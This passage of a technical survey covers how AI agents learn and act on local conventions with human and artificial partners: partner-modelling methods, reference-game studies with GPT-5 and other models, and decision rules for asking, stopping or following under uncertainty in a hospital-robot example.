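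The full test is more complex than this version. It averages over the whole history, can combine several scores, and learns during the interaction how much the result should vary. Albrecht and colleagues report that it is highly accurate and needs little computation. A wrong model can still pass, however. Suppose staff keep left on the wards and right in the basement, and four in five of the robot's encounters are on the wards. The model "left, with 20% exceptions" then predicts the overall share of left passages correctly, so the score above doesn't reveal the error. The designers would need another score that checks whether the exceptions cluster in one place.

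A rejection also leaves the agent without a convention to follow. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it could then try a new set of hypotheses or switch to a default plan. Testing still has an advantage over a trained best response, which would give no warning of a mismatch.

### Separating rules from conventions

An agent that already knows which parts of a task are open to convention has much less to infer. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's neural network into a task module, which every partner shares, and a separate module for each partner. In situation s, the agent's policy with partner i is

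πᵢ(a | s) = (1/Zᵢ) g_task(a | s) · gᵢ(a | z)

Each g assigns a probability to every action, z is the task module's summary of the situation, and Zᵢ rescales the products so they sum to 1. Suppose the task module assigns 0.45 to left, 0.45 to right and 0.10 to walking straight on, and the module for a colleague who keeps left assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The combined probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

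Nothing so far forces the modules to divide the work in this way, so training adds a penalty:

D(s) = Σ_a | g_task(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |

This pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's policies with its n training partners. If only one action works, the agent takes it with everyone, so the task module learns it as a rule. If two actions work and partners are divided between them, the task module assigns probability to both. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, starts a fresh partner module and continues training. It explores only the options open to convention, without relearning the rules of the task.

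The approach assumes that people carry a convention from one task to the next, which Shih and colleagues tested with 23 pairs of people. Each pair tried to pick the same one of four options without communicating, in three different situations, some of which had two equally good options. After five tries at each, they moved on to a new task. When the new task had the same two good options as before, pairs coordinated well on their first attempt. They did much worse when it had a new combination of two good options.

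With artificial partners, the version with the penalty generally adapted better than the alternatives in a similar choice game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. But the agent was always told which partner it had and needed further training with each new one. The underlying theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is no evidence of their choice in another, so a robot that reasoned this way would have to relearn the convention in every corridor.

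But if all the training partners keep left, the task module will learn this local convention as a general rule of walking, and the agent will adapt more slowly to people who keep right.

### Learning the candidates and tracking changes

TALENTS learns its list of candidates from recorded play and is designed for partners who change. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives a fuller account. Like GAMMA, it trains a model of players' styles that can generate new partners. It then clusters the styles and trains an agent that is given its practice partner's cluster as input.

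With a real partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and the agent updates the clusters' weights in two steps:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · P(a | s, c)^η

w_c(new) = (1 − α) w̃_c + α / K

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1. K is the number of clusters, and η sets how fast the agent learns. With η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step takes a small fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among all the clusters, so no cluster's weight falls close to zero. This method is called fixed share.

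In the hospital, suppose α is 0.05 and η is 1. After 20 passages on the left, the robot gives the left convention a weight of about 0.97. If staff then change sides, the weight falls to 0.86 after one passage on the right, 0.60 after two and 0.29 after three. Ordinary Bayesian updating would need 21 passages on the right to favour that side. But the robot can never be more than about 97% sure, and three exceptions in a row would make it favour the wrong side.

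The TALENTS papers used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The table gives the agents' average scores, taken from the fuller account, when playing with 12 simulated partners not used in training. All three agents learned from the same population of 24 partners, each trained to prefer certain jobs.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to the population |
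|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The test partners came from the same training process as the population, which should favour an agent that learns to recognise the population's clusters. But TALENTS also led in the first three kitchens when its population came from Fictitious Co-Play or MEP. In the forced-coordination kitchen, where the layout fixes who does what, the plain best response did better. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step kept its belief about the original partner and scored lower in the second half.

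The researchers also had 119 people each play a four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, even though TALENTS had learned without human data. People also rated it as more fluent and more trustworthy than the plain best response agent. The rounds used only three of the kitchens, and the study did not test whether TALENTS had correctly identified what a person was doing.

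Fixed share guarantees that, as a game gets longer, the agent's average loss comes close to that of someone who picks the best cluster for each stretch of the game in hindsight, provided the partner doesn't change too often. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* concludes that when a partner uses an entirely new strategy, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. That seems too strong, because the loss measures how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, not how well the team does. The closest known strategy may also be a poor guide. The paper acknowledges that the agent can adapt only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

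### Correct beliefs that do not change behaviour

An agent can recognise what its partner is doing and still carry on with a plan that no longer fits. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, with agents that use a language model to choose jobs in Overcooked, such as chopping or washing up. Their agent infers the partner's current job by Bayes' rule. If the partner does something very unlikely for that job, the agent may stop what it is doing and ask the language model for a new plan.

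The agent checks whether a partner's action contradicts its current belief before updating that belief. If it updated first, the new belief might explain the action and hide the contradiction. To avoid reacting to every stray movement, the agent interrupts itself only if it was confident in its earlier belief and that belief had been stable for some time.

Goel and colleagues compared the new agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent. In the open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's job with 79% and 78% accuracy. But when ProAgent was right about its partner, it chose or continued an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. In the same kitchen, with one group of partners, the new agent averaged 1,533 points and made two new plans per game, while an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 points and made 43 new plans.

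They also tested each use of the belief separately. With those same partners, telling the language model about the belief without allowing interruptions gave 1,190 points, and allowing interruptions without telling it gave 1,405. Scores varied widely between games, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a belief is of limited use if it affects only the next plan and not the current one. All the partners were simulated. GAMMA and TALENTS still scored higher in most settings, which Goel and colleagues attribute mainly to the language model's weakness as a planner.

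## Building shared terms with people in conversation

Like hand signals, the names people invent for things are hard to list in advance. A building crew may settle on a name for an oddly shaped clamp halfway through a job. An agent that works with people through language has to learn such names during the conversation, and sometimes help create them.

### The repeated reference game

Psychologists have used the repeated reference game since the 1960s to study how people build shared terms. Two players see the same set of pictures, often tangrams, which are abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. One player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. They usually see the pictures in different orders, so "the third one" doesn't help. Each picture comes up several times, so the pair can build on earlier rounds.

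Descriptions get shorter with repetition. In an example from Hawkins, Franke and colleagues' *From partners to populations* (2021), a director starts with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ends with "martini". This usually takes three to six repetitions. People who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand the short version, and directors seem to know this. When Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the matcher after six rounds, directors went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new matcher.

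Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. In another experiment, people repeatedly described the same pictures for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer. Directors also keep their descriptions long when they learn that the matcher is still making mistakes.

A name like "martini" is a local convention between two people, since "wine glass" might have worked as well. Some researchers call it a conceptual pact and reserve "convention" for the practices of a whole community. Pacts also depend on what the pair has said before. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark asked speakers to identify one shoe among several for a partner, which led the speakers to use names like "the pennyloafer". Many kept using the name when no other shoe was in view and "the shoe" would have been enough.

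### What one partner reveals about a community

Hawkins and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which people hold beliefs at two levels. One level, φₖ, is what words mean to partner k. The other, Θ, is what words tend to mean across the community, including how much people differ. After a conversation that produced the observations Dₖ, Bayes' rule gives

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ)

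P(Θ) is what the person believed about the community beforehand. P(φₖ | Θ) is how likely partner k's usage would be in such a community, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how likely the partner's behaviour would be given that usage.

The model also explains why descriptions start long. The director looks for the description u with the best balance of information and effort:

U(u) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u)

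L(o | u) is the probability that the matcher picks the intended object o after hearing u, c(u) is the number of words in u, and w is the weight given to brevity. The director is unsure what words mean to the matcher, so the model averages this value over the possible meanings.

In one simulation with two objects, the director knows two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the matcher. Either word alone misleads the matcher 45% of the time, but both mislead together only about 20% of the time (0.45²). About half the time the words contradict each other, and the matcher ignores them and guesses. Logarithmic scoring makes a confident mistake much worse than a guess, so the director starts by using both words. Each success makes the director more certain of what the words mean to the matcher, until the second word is no longer worth the effort.

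The two levels make people cautious about generalising. Suppose, for example, that an agent on a building site thinks there is a 5% chance that the crew has a shared name for a clamp, "the crab". Each worker has a 90% chance of using the name if it is shared and a 10% chance if it isn't. Hearing one worker use it raises the probability that it is shared to 32%, hearing a second raises it to 81%, and hearing a third raises it to 97%. As in the corridor, repeats by the same worker and uses copied from the agent add little or nothing. After hearing only the first worker, the agent can say "the crab" to that worker but should give a stranger a fuller description.

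Simpler models can't explain both parts of this behaviour. If people kept a single set of meanings for everyone, a director would have no reason to give a new partner longer descriptions. If they kept a separate set for each partner, they would start from scratch with each new one, and no name would spread.

Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three in turn and knew when the partner changed. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but people's first descriptions were shorter with each new partner than with the one before. Only the two-level model predicted all three results. Its simulations used two objects and a few words, so they reproduce the direction of these effects but not the lengths of the descriptions.

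### People paired with GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of copies of GPT-5, and mixed pairs of one person and GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each covered the same ten tangrams. The director and matcher swapped roles every round, and after each round both saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen. The analysis included 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus directions for formatting its answers.

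The table shows how each kind of pair changed from the start of the game to the end. Word overlap compares two descriptions of the same figure from successive blocks. It is the number of words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
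| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure at the end |

The AI pairs reached 86% accuracy by the second block and 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs improved about as steadily as human pairs but never caught up. All three kinds of pair improved by a statistically significant amount on every measure, though length dropped by only two words for AI pairs.

Shortening a description lowers its overlap score, even if the remaining words are the same. If a director cuts a description of 20 different words to six of those words, the overlap is only 6/20, or 0.30. Some of the AI pairs' lead therefore comes from repeating long descriptions almost unchanged.

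After the game, the students rated how helpful their partners were and how well their partners took the student's perspective, used their shared history and adapted to the student. They rated human partners significantly higher on all four. Of the students who had played with GPT-5, 83% correctly believed their partner was an AI, while 12% of those with a human partner wrongly thought theirs was.

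### Why mixed pairs did badly

Jones and colleagues considered several explanations. One was length, since GPT-5 wrote long descriptions and people wrote longer ones to GPT-5 than to each other. Another was style. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in AI pairs, where most of the others listed shapes or mixed the two approaches. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. GPT-5 also seemed not to learn from success with human partners. Other directors reused more of a description if it had worked last time, but GPT-5 showed no significant tendency to do so with human matchers.

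A second experiment, with 142 people, tried to reduce these differences with a new prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs' messages became about as short as those of human pairs, with a similar mix of styles, and GPT-5 reused more of the descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved slightly, and people rated GPT-5 higher on every question, but accuracy and word overlap were still significantly lower than in human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well together, and their descriptions were as short as people's.

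The new prompt made GPT-5 much harder to recognise as an AI, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. An agent can therefore seem human without coordinating the way a person does, and its partners may not realise they need to explain more.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others and did not test it directly. It fits the success of the AI pairs, because two copies of a model are likely to interpret a description in the same way. Pairing copies of one model resembles self-play, while pairing different models would be closer to cross-play.

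In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired AI models in a similar game with pictures of baskets. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies averaged 77% accuracy in the final round. When GPT-5.2 played with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, no combination got above 63%. The researchers ran each combination at most twice, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that mixed pairs of any kind may have trouble.

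The main experiment had 89 pairs, and each player kept the same role for four rounds. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% in human pairs. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was the matcher, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 points per round. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it to clarify, then gave up.

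Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies also got worse, from 92% to 77%, whereas the GPT-5 pairs in the tangram study had improved. *TRACE* (2026) cites an earlier study of five models by Zhao and Conwell, in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds but AI pairs formed no comparable conventions.

Researchers from the tangram and basket studies then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had AI pairs play the basket game under two prompts. One asked them to be informative but concise, and the other told them to keep shortening their descriptions. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 pairs used an average of 710 words per round and shortened their descriptions only slightly. With the second, they used 76% fewer words, and by the fifth round they described each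 basket in about three words with 97.5% accuracy. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the required output format, so the result can't be attributed to the instruction to shorten alone.

Accuracy was high under both prompts. The models could still see the pictures from earlier rounds, which the original basket study had removed. The earlier decline may therefore have come partly from the missing pictures, not only from an inability to build on a shared history.

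### Copying a term, understanding it and knowing who shares it

A director that reuses its partner's words may only be copying them. Similarly, if the director repeats a description and earlier feedback showed which figure it meant, a matcher with a complete transcript can look up the answer without working out why the words fit. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, guarded against this when training a model as a matcher by showing it the pictures again in a new order, so that it couldn't reuse the label that had gone with the same description before. The GPT-5 pairs' rapid rise to 99% with almost unchanged descriptions is what such a lookup would produce, though Jones and colleagues did not establish how GPT-5 did it.

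Understanding a term includes knowing which of the alternatives it refers to. In some of the less accurate basket games, pairs settled on a label like "dark round basket" and kept repeating it, although it could apply to several baskets. Language models can be good matchers when the choice is easy. Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that several models were close to human level when choosing among four photographs. But in Zeng and colleagues' study, which used a dozen or more similar baskets, the pairing of a human director with GPT-5.2 as matcher began with the lowest accuracy of the four pairings.

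A player can understand a term and still use it with someone who has never heard it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' shared words belong to a particular partnership by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combines what a player in one game said about a figure with what a player in another game said about the same figure at a similar stage. Both players had described the figure before, but not to each other. If a name comes from a pair's shared history, both players in an artificial pair should seldom use it.

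When people played, about one turn in five contained wording the partners shared in real pairs, but hardly any did in artificial pairs of players who had never played together. With GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair, because GPT-5 players described the shapes in the same way whether or not they had played together.

This test could miss a small effect of shared history. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two of them would have some wording in common. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to develop names, because a figure came up 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 for people. A more direct test would be to give the model a new partner halfway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people, and check whether it goes back to full descriptions.

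### The Collaboration Gap

Partners may also need to agree on a whole system for describing things before they can start a task. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) with 32 language models and six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe squares and moves however they liked.

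Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. This separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left from the agent's last valid position. An agent that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

With the full map, about half the models solved nearly every maze. Splitting the map significantly reduced the scores of about a third of them. When each model worked with a copy of itself, almost all did worse than alone, and some small models that were good at solving mazes did very badly.

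Even two copies of one model can end up using different conventions. In one failure, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the other copy read them as column then row. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining its coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the information it lacked. When it worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's looser format, so skill at adopting a partner's conventions can hurt performance if those conventions are poor. A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of a weaker model, more than bringing o3 in later did.

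No people took part, and newer models may do better. Still, stating a coordinate system takes one sentence and can prevent an error that is hard to notice later. It is a sensible precaution with people too, at least for conventions as easy to define as the order of two numbers.

### Training models to form conventions

Developers can train models to shorten their descriptions without being prompted to. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often introduce something with a long phrase and refer to it more briefly afterwards. They made about 21,000 pairs of alternatives from these scripts. Some pairs trained the model to prefer the shorter phrase for a later mention, while others trained it to prefer the full phrase for a first mention, so that it wouldn't use a short name before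 its partner could know what the name meant.

They then tested the models in a reference game in which the director had to describe a word for an everyday object without saying it. Over six repetitions, a trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 to 31 characters, and became more accurate. A trained version of Meta's Llama shortened its messages by 14%. People's messages ended at about 17 characters. In all these games the matcher was another language model, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand the trained models' shortened messages.

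Vaduguru and colleagues did test their models with people. Their training needs no examples of people forming conventions.

1. A director model writes four descriptions of a picture, given the game so far.
2. A matcher model guesses which picture each one means.
3. The shortest description that led to a correct guess becomes the preferred one.
4. Training makes the director more likely to produce that description than any that were longer or failed.

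This rewards a balance of information and effort much like the one in Hawkins and colleagues' model of human directors. Both parts are necessary, because training for success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone left a simulated matcher's accuracy close to chance.

The trained models played with 125 people, who acted as matchers. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to these models than to ones trained without the reward for brevity. People can therefore learn short names that a model introduces, even when the model has practised only with other models.

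But the model was always the director, and people never got to propose a name. An agent that joins an established crew mostly needs to learn the names the crew already uses. The same kind of training could be adapted for this by giving the model practice partners who already have names for things and rewarding it for using the right names with each partner.

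## Acting while the convention is uncertain

An agent often has to act before it is sure of the local convention. It can follow the likelier convention, ask someone, watch for longer, or take a fallback action that works under any of the possible conventions, such as stopping or using a policy that doesn't rely on a convention. The best choice depends on how sure the agent is, how harmful each mistake would be, and what drawbacks each precaution has.

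### Thresholds in the hospital

In the hospital example, a clash costs the robot 10, stopping costs 2, asking costs 1 and watching one more passage costs 0.5. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the likelier side. If it takes that side, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and loses an average of 10(1 − p). Asking costs 1, provided the answer is reliable, so following is cheaper than asking only if

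10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.90

If nobody can answer and stopping is the only alternative, following the convention has the lower expected loss when 10(1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.80. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the alternative's loss to the loss from a clash. If the loss from a clash were 100, the robot would need to be 99% sure before it followed a convention without asking.

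Suppose the robot has seen one passage on the left, so p is 0.80. Following and stopping now each have a loss of 2, and asking has a loss of 1. If nobody can answer, the robot can also watch one more passage and then choose. The average loss from doing so is as follows.

1. The robot pays 0.5 to watch.
2. The next passage is on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The robot's belief in the left convention then rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. It keeps left, at an average loss of about 0.59.
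3. The next passage is on the right with probability 0.32. The belief then falls to 0.16/0.32 = 0.50. Picking a side would cost an average of 5, so the robot stops and loses 2.
4. The total is 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.59 + 0.32 × 2, or about 1.54.

Watching therefore saves 0.46 compared with acting at once, but only because the robot can act differently afterwards. A robot that could not stop would have to pick a side whatever it saw. Its average loss from clashes would still be 2, and watching would add 0.5 to that.

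These figures cover only the next encounter, so they understate the value of learning. At even odds, the best plan that starts with watching has an expected loss of 0.5 + 1.54 = 2.04, slightly more than stopping. A robot that repeats this calculation at every encounter will stop every time, and unless it learns from the people it lets by, it will never find out which side they use. Over ten encounters, its total loss is 20. If it instead watches until one side leads by three passages and then keeps to that side, its total loss averages about 3.9, with 2.4 from watching and 1.5 from later clashes. If it asks once, its total loss is 1.

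However, asking helps only if the answers are reliable enough. If staff name the wrong side one time in ten, a robot that starts from even odds and follows their answer loses an average of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 at the next encounter, so asking is no better than stopping.

### When one rare outcome is severe

Averaging losses can make a rare but serious harm easy to overlook. Suppose one clash in 10,000 injures somebody, and the designers assign an injury a loss of 1,000. This adds only 0.1 to the average loss from a clash. A robot that is 95% sure of the convention would lose about 0.5 on average by following it and 2 by stopping, so it follows. In a million such encounters, robots would clash with people about 50,000 times and injure about five of them. The designers might accept that, but they should make the decision openly.

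An average is also a suitable measure only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow for mistakes that can't be undone. They score each round by the probability of avoiding irreparable harm and multiply the scores instead of adding them. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding irreparable harm in each round, its chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

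Another approach is to ignore the probabilities and prepare for the worst case. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares two such rules. Maximin utility picks the policy whose lowest score with any partner is highest. Minimax regret measures how far each policy falls short of the best possible score with each partner, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

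In the hospital, a robot that knew the convention would lose nothing, so regret equals loss and both rules give the same answer. If nobody can answer, following could lose as much as 10 and stopping at most 2, so both rules choose stopping. The rules differ if some situations are bad whatever the agent does. Suppose the corridor may be so crowded that the robot loses 10 whichever action it takes. Every action then has the same worst score, so maximin utility cannot choose among them. Minimax regret still chooses stopping, because every action has zero regret in a crowded corridor and the choice depends only on the other situations.

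Villin and colleagues turned these rules into training methods. While the agent learns, the algorithm shifts the mix of practice partners towards those the agent does worst with. The table shows average scores across two kitchens in a cooking game, played with partners who were not part of the training.

| Training method | Average score | Score with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 195.7 | 66.0 |
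| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal weight on every partner | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Oddly, a cautious method also had the best average. It even beat the equal-weight method on the average over the training partners, which equal weighting is designed to maximise. Some of its advantage must therefore come from easier learning rather than from caution itself.

A cautious agent can miss the benefits of cooperation, just as a robot that always stops never benefits from a convention. In a simpler test, a three-round prisoner's dilemma, the maximin agent trained mostly against a partner who always betrayed it. It learned to secure at least 3 points, compared with 2 for the equal-weight agent, but never learned what to do with a partner who cooperated. Its largest shortfall was 9 points, compared with 3.79 for the minimax-regret agent.

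Villin and colleagues also extend their guarantees to new partners who behave almost like the training ones, but these guarantees weaken quickly in long tasks. In a task with 200 steps worth between 0 and 1 point each, if a partner moves only half a percentage point of probability from one action to another, the bound allows the agent to lose all 200 points it could earn.

Designers can instead limit the probability of harm and let the agent choose the highest-scoring action within that limit. The table compares the rules when the agent can only follow the convention or stop.

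| Belief in the likelier side | Lowest average cost | Best worst case | At most a 5% chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 0.90 | Follow | Stop | Stop |
| 0.99 | Follow | Stop | Follow |

A limit on risk seems the most suitable rule for a severe but avoidable harm, because it still lets the agent follow a convention eventually. However, the limit is only as reliable as the probability estimates it uses. If it applies to each encounter, the total risk can still grow with the number of encounters, so designers should calculate the limit from the total risk they can accept.

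### Seldonian ad hoc teamwork

Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, developed a way to check such a limit before a policy goes into use. Seldonian methods, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, let a designer specify unwanted behaviour and then return only policies that pass a statistical test against it. The problem is to find the policy P that solves

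maximise r(P), subject to Pr( g(P) ≥ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r(P) is the policy's average reward, g(P) is its average score on a measure of good behaviour, such as avoiding collisions, and d is the lowest acceptable score. The designer also chooses δ, the accepted chance of error. The probability is over random variation in the data, so if the designer repeated the whole procedure with fresh recordings, it should return an unacceptable policy at most a fraction δ of the time.

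The designer supplies recordings of earlier episodes, a set of candidate policies, and a list of possible teammate types. The algorithm then takes five steps.

1. It splits the recordings into two parts.
2. From one part, it estimates how the task responds to actions and which type best fits each teammate.
3. From the other part, it estimates how each candidate would have behaved. If a candidate would have taken a recorded action with probability 0.8 and the policy in use at the time took it with probability 0.4, that action counts double.
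4. It subtracts a margin for chance from each estimate. The margin is larger when there are fewer recordings or more candidates.
5. It keeps the candidates that still reach d and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. If none does, it returns "No Solution".

The teammate types make the estimates in the third step less noisy. A wrong type does not bias the estimates, as long as the designer knows the probabilities with which the earlier policies acted. If a convention is missing from the list, the test needs more data but is still valid, which is an advantage over the type-based methods that rely on a belief.

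Zorzi and colleagues tried the method in three simulated tasks. In the smallest, three agents advance along a chain only when all of them choose the same one of two actions, and policies were judged by how often the agents agreed. A method that chose the highest estimated reward picked an unacceptable policy between 10% and 25% of the time, while the Seldonian method never did. With only 20 recorded episodes, the Seldonian method found an acceptable policy about a quarter of the time and otherwise returned none. In a two-player version of blackjack, it needed at least 5,000 episodes to return any policies. In a foraging game, it succeeded about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes, using the less strict of two ways to calculate the margin. That version also returned a few unacceptable policies in blackjack when data were very scarce.

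The guarantee holds only if teammates keep behaving as they did in the recordings and their choice of action in a given situation doesn't depend on the agent's new policy. A guarantee based on one hospital's recordings therefore doesn't apply in another with a different convention, and it no longer holds if staff change which side they use. The tests also included only teammates whose type was on the list, and no people took part.

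The guarantee covers an average over episodes, and a policy with a good average can still do serious harm in one of them. A designer could make the measure count only severe events, so that its average is the probability of a severe event in an episode. But showing that such events are rare takes a lot of data. Even direct trials of a policy must include about 3,000 episodes without any harm to show with 95% confidence that it causes harm in fewer than one episode in 1,000.

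When the algorithm returns "No Solution", the agent still has to act, so it needs either a fallback that the designers have checked separately or someone to ask.

### When to ask

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does and the agent would not otherwise learn it in time. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) made both conditions precise in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid wants to go to a different goal from its teammate, whose moves will reveal its goal by the fifth step. Asking may help if the agent has to commit at the fourth step, but is unnecessary if it can wait until the seventh. Similarly, a hospital robot at the far end of a corridor does not need to ask how people pass each other if it will see several do so before it reaches them.

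Within the period when a question might help, the agent calculates its value as

V(q) = (average cost without an answer) − (average cost after an answer)

and asks only if this is more than the question costs. At a belief of 0.80, the hospital robot would lose 2 without an answer and nothing after one, so asking is worth up to 2.

Macke and colleagues tested this in a simulated workshop, where a robot had to bring the right tool to one of 50 workstations without knowing which one the worker was heading for. It could ask whether the worker's goal was among a set of stations. Their method did about as well as simpler rules when long questions carried the same penalty as short ones, and much better when the penalty grew with each station named. The simulated worker always took a shortest route and told the truth. People don't reliably do either, and they may be too busy to reply.

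Language models can weigh whether a question in ordinary words is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, in which a model lists what a user might want, predicts the likely answers to a question, and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

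REVOIR also accounts for what an agent can learn by acting, since a user may correct its mistakes. When simulated users could easily make corrections, it asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Similarly, a coding agent that is unsure how to word a commit message can try one form and see whether a checking program rejects it. The hospital robot has less reason to learn this way, because each mistake it learns from may cause a clash.

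The method looks only one step ahead and considers only the current request. An agent using it therefore probably asks too few questions about conventions, since one answer about which side people use is useful at every later encounter. Models that thought for longer before responding, without the method, tended to ask fewer questions and did not consistently give better answers.

Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Value of Information* that weighing the benefit of each question did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The hospital thresholds show why a fixed level is a poor guide, since they change with how bad a clash would be. People appear to make a similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their choice using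 expected regret and describes clarifying questions as a balance between caution and the pressure to act.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied agents that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask a mentor, who shows them what to do in the current situation. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent either has to keep asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn under ordinary conditions, there is an algorithm that needs to ask less and less often, and whose extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to tasks where an agent's actions permanently change the situations it meets later.

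A choice between "always left" and "always right" is easy to learn in this sense. Conventions are difficult because they can break another assumption, that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Two hospitals can have identical corridors and opposite conventions. If an agent's description of a situation leaves out the building, the agent would apply the first hospital's convention in the second, where it is wrong, and see no reason to ask the mentor again.

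### The San Francisco power cut

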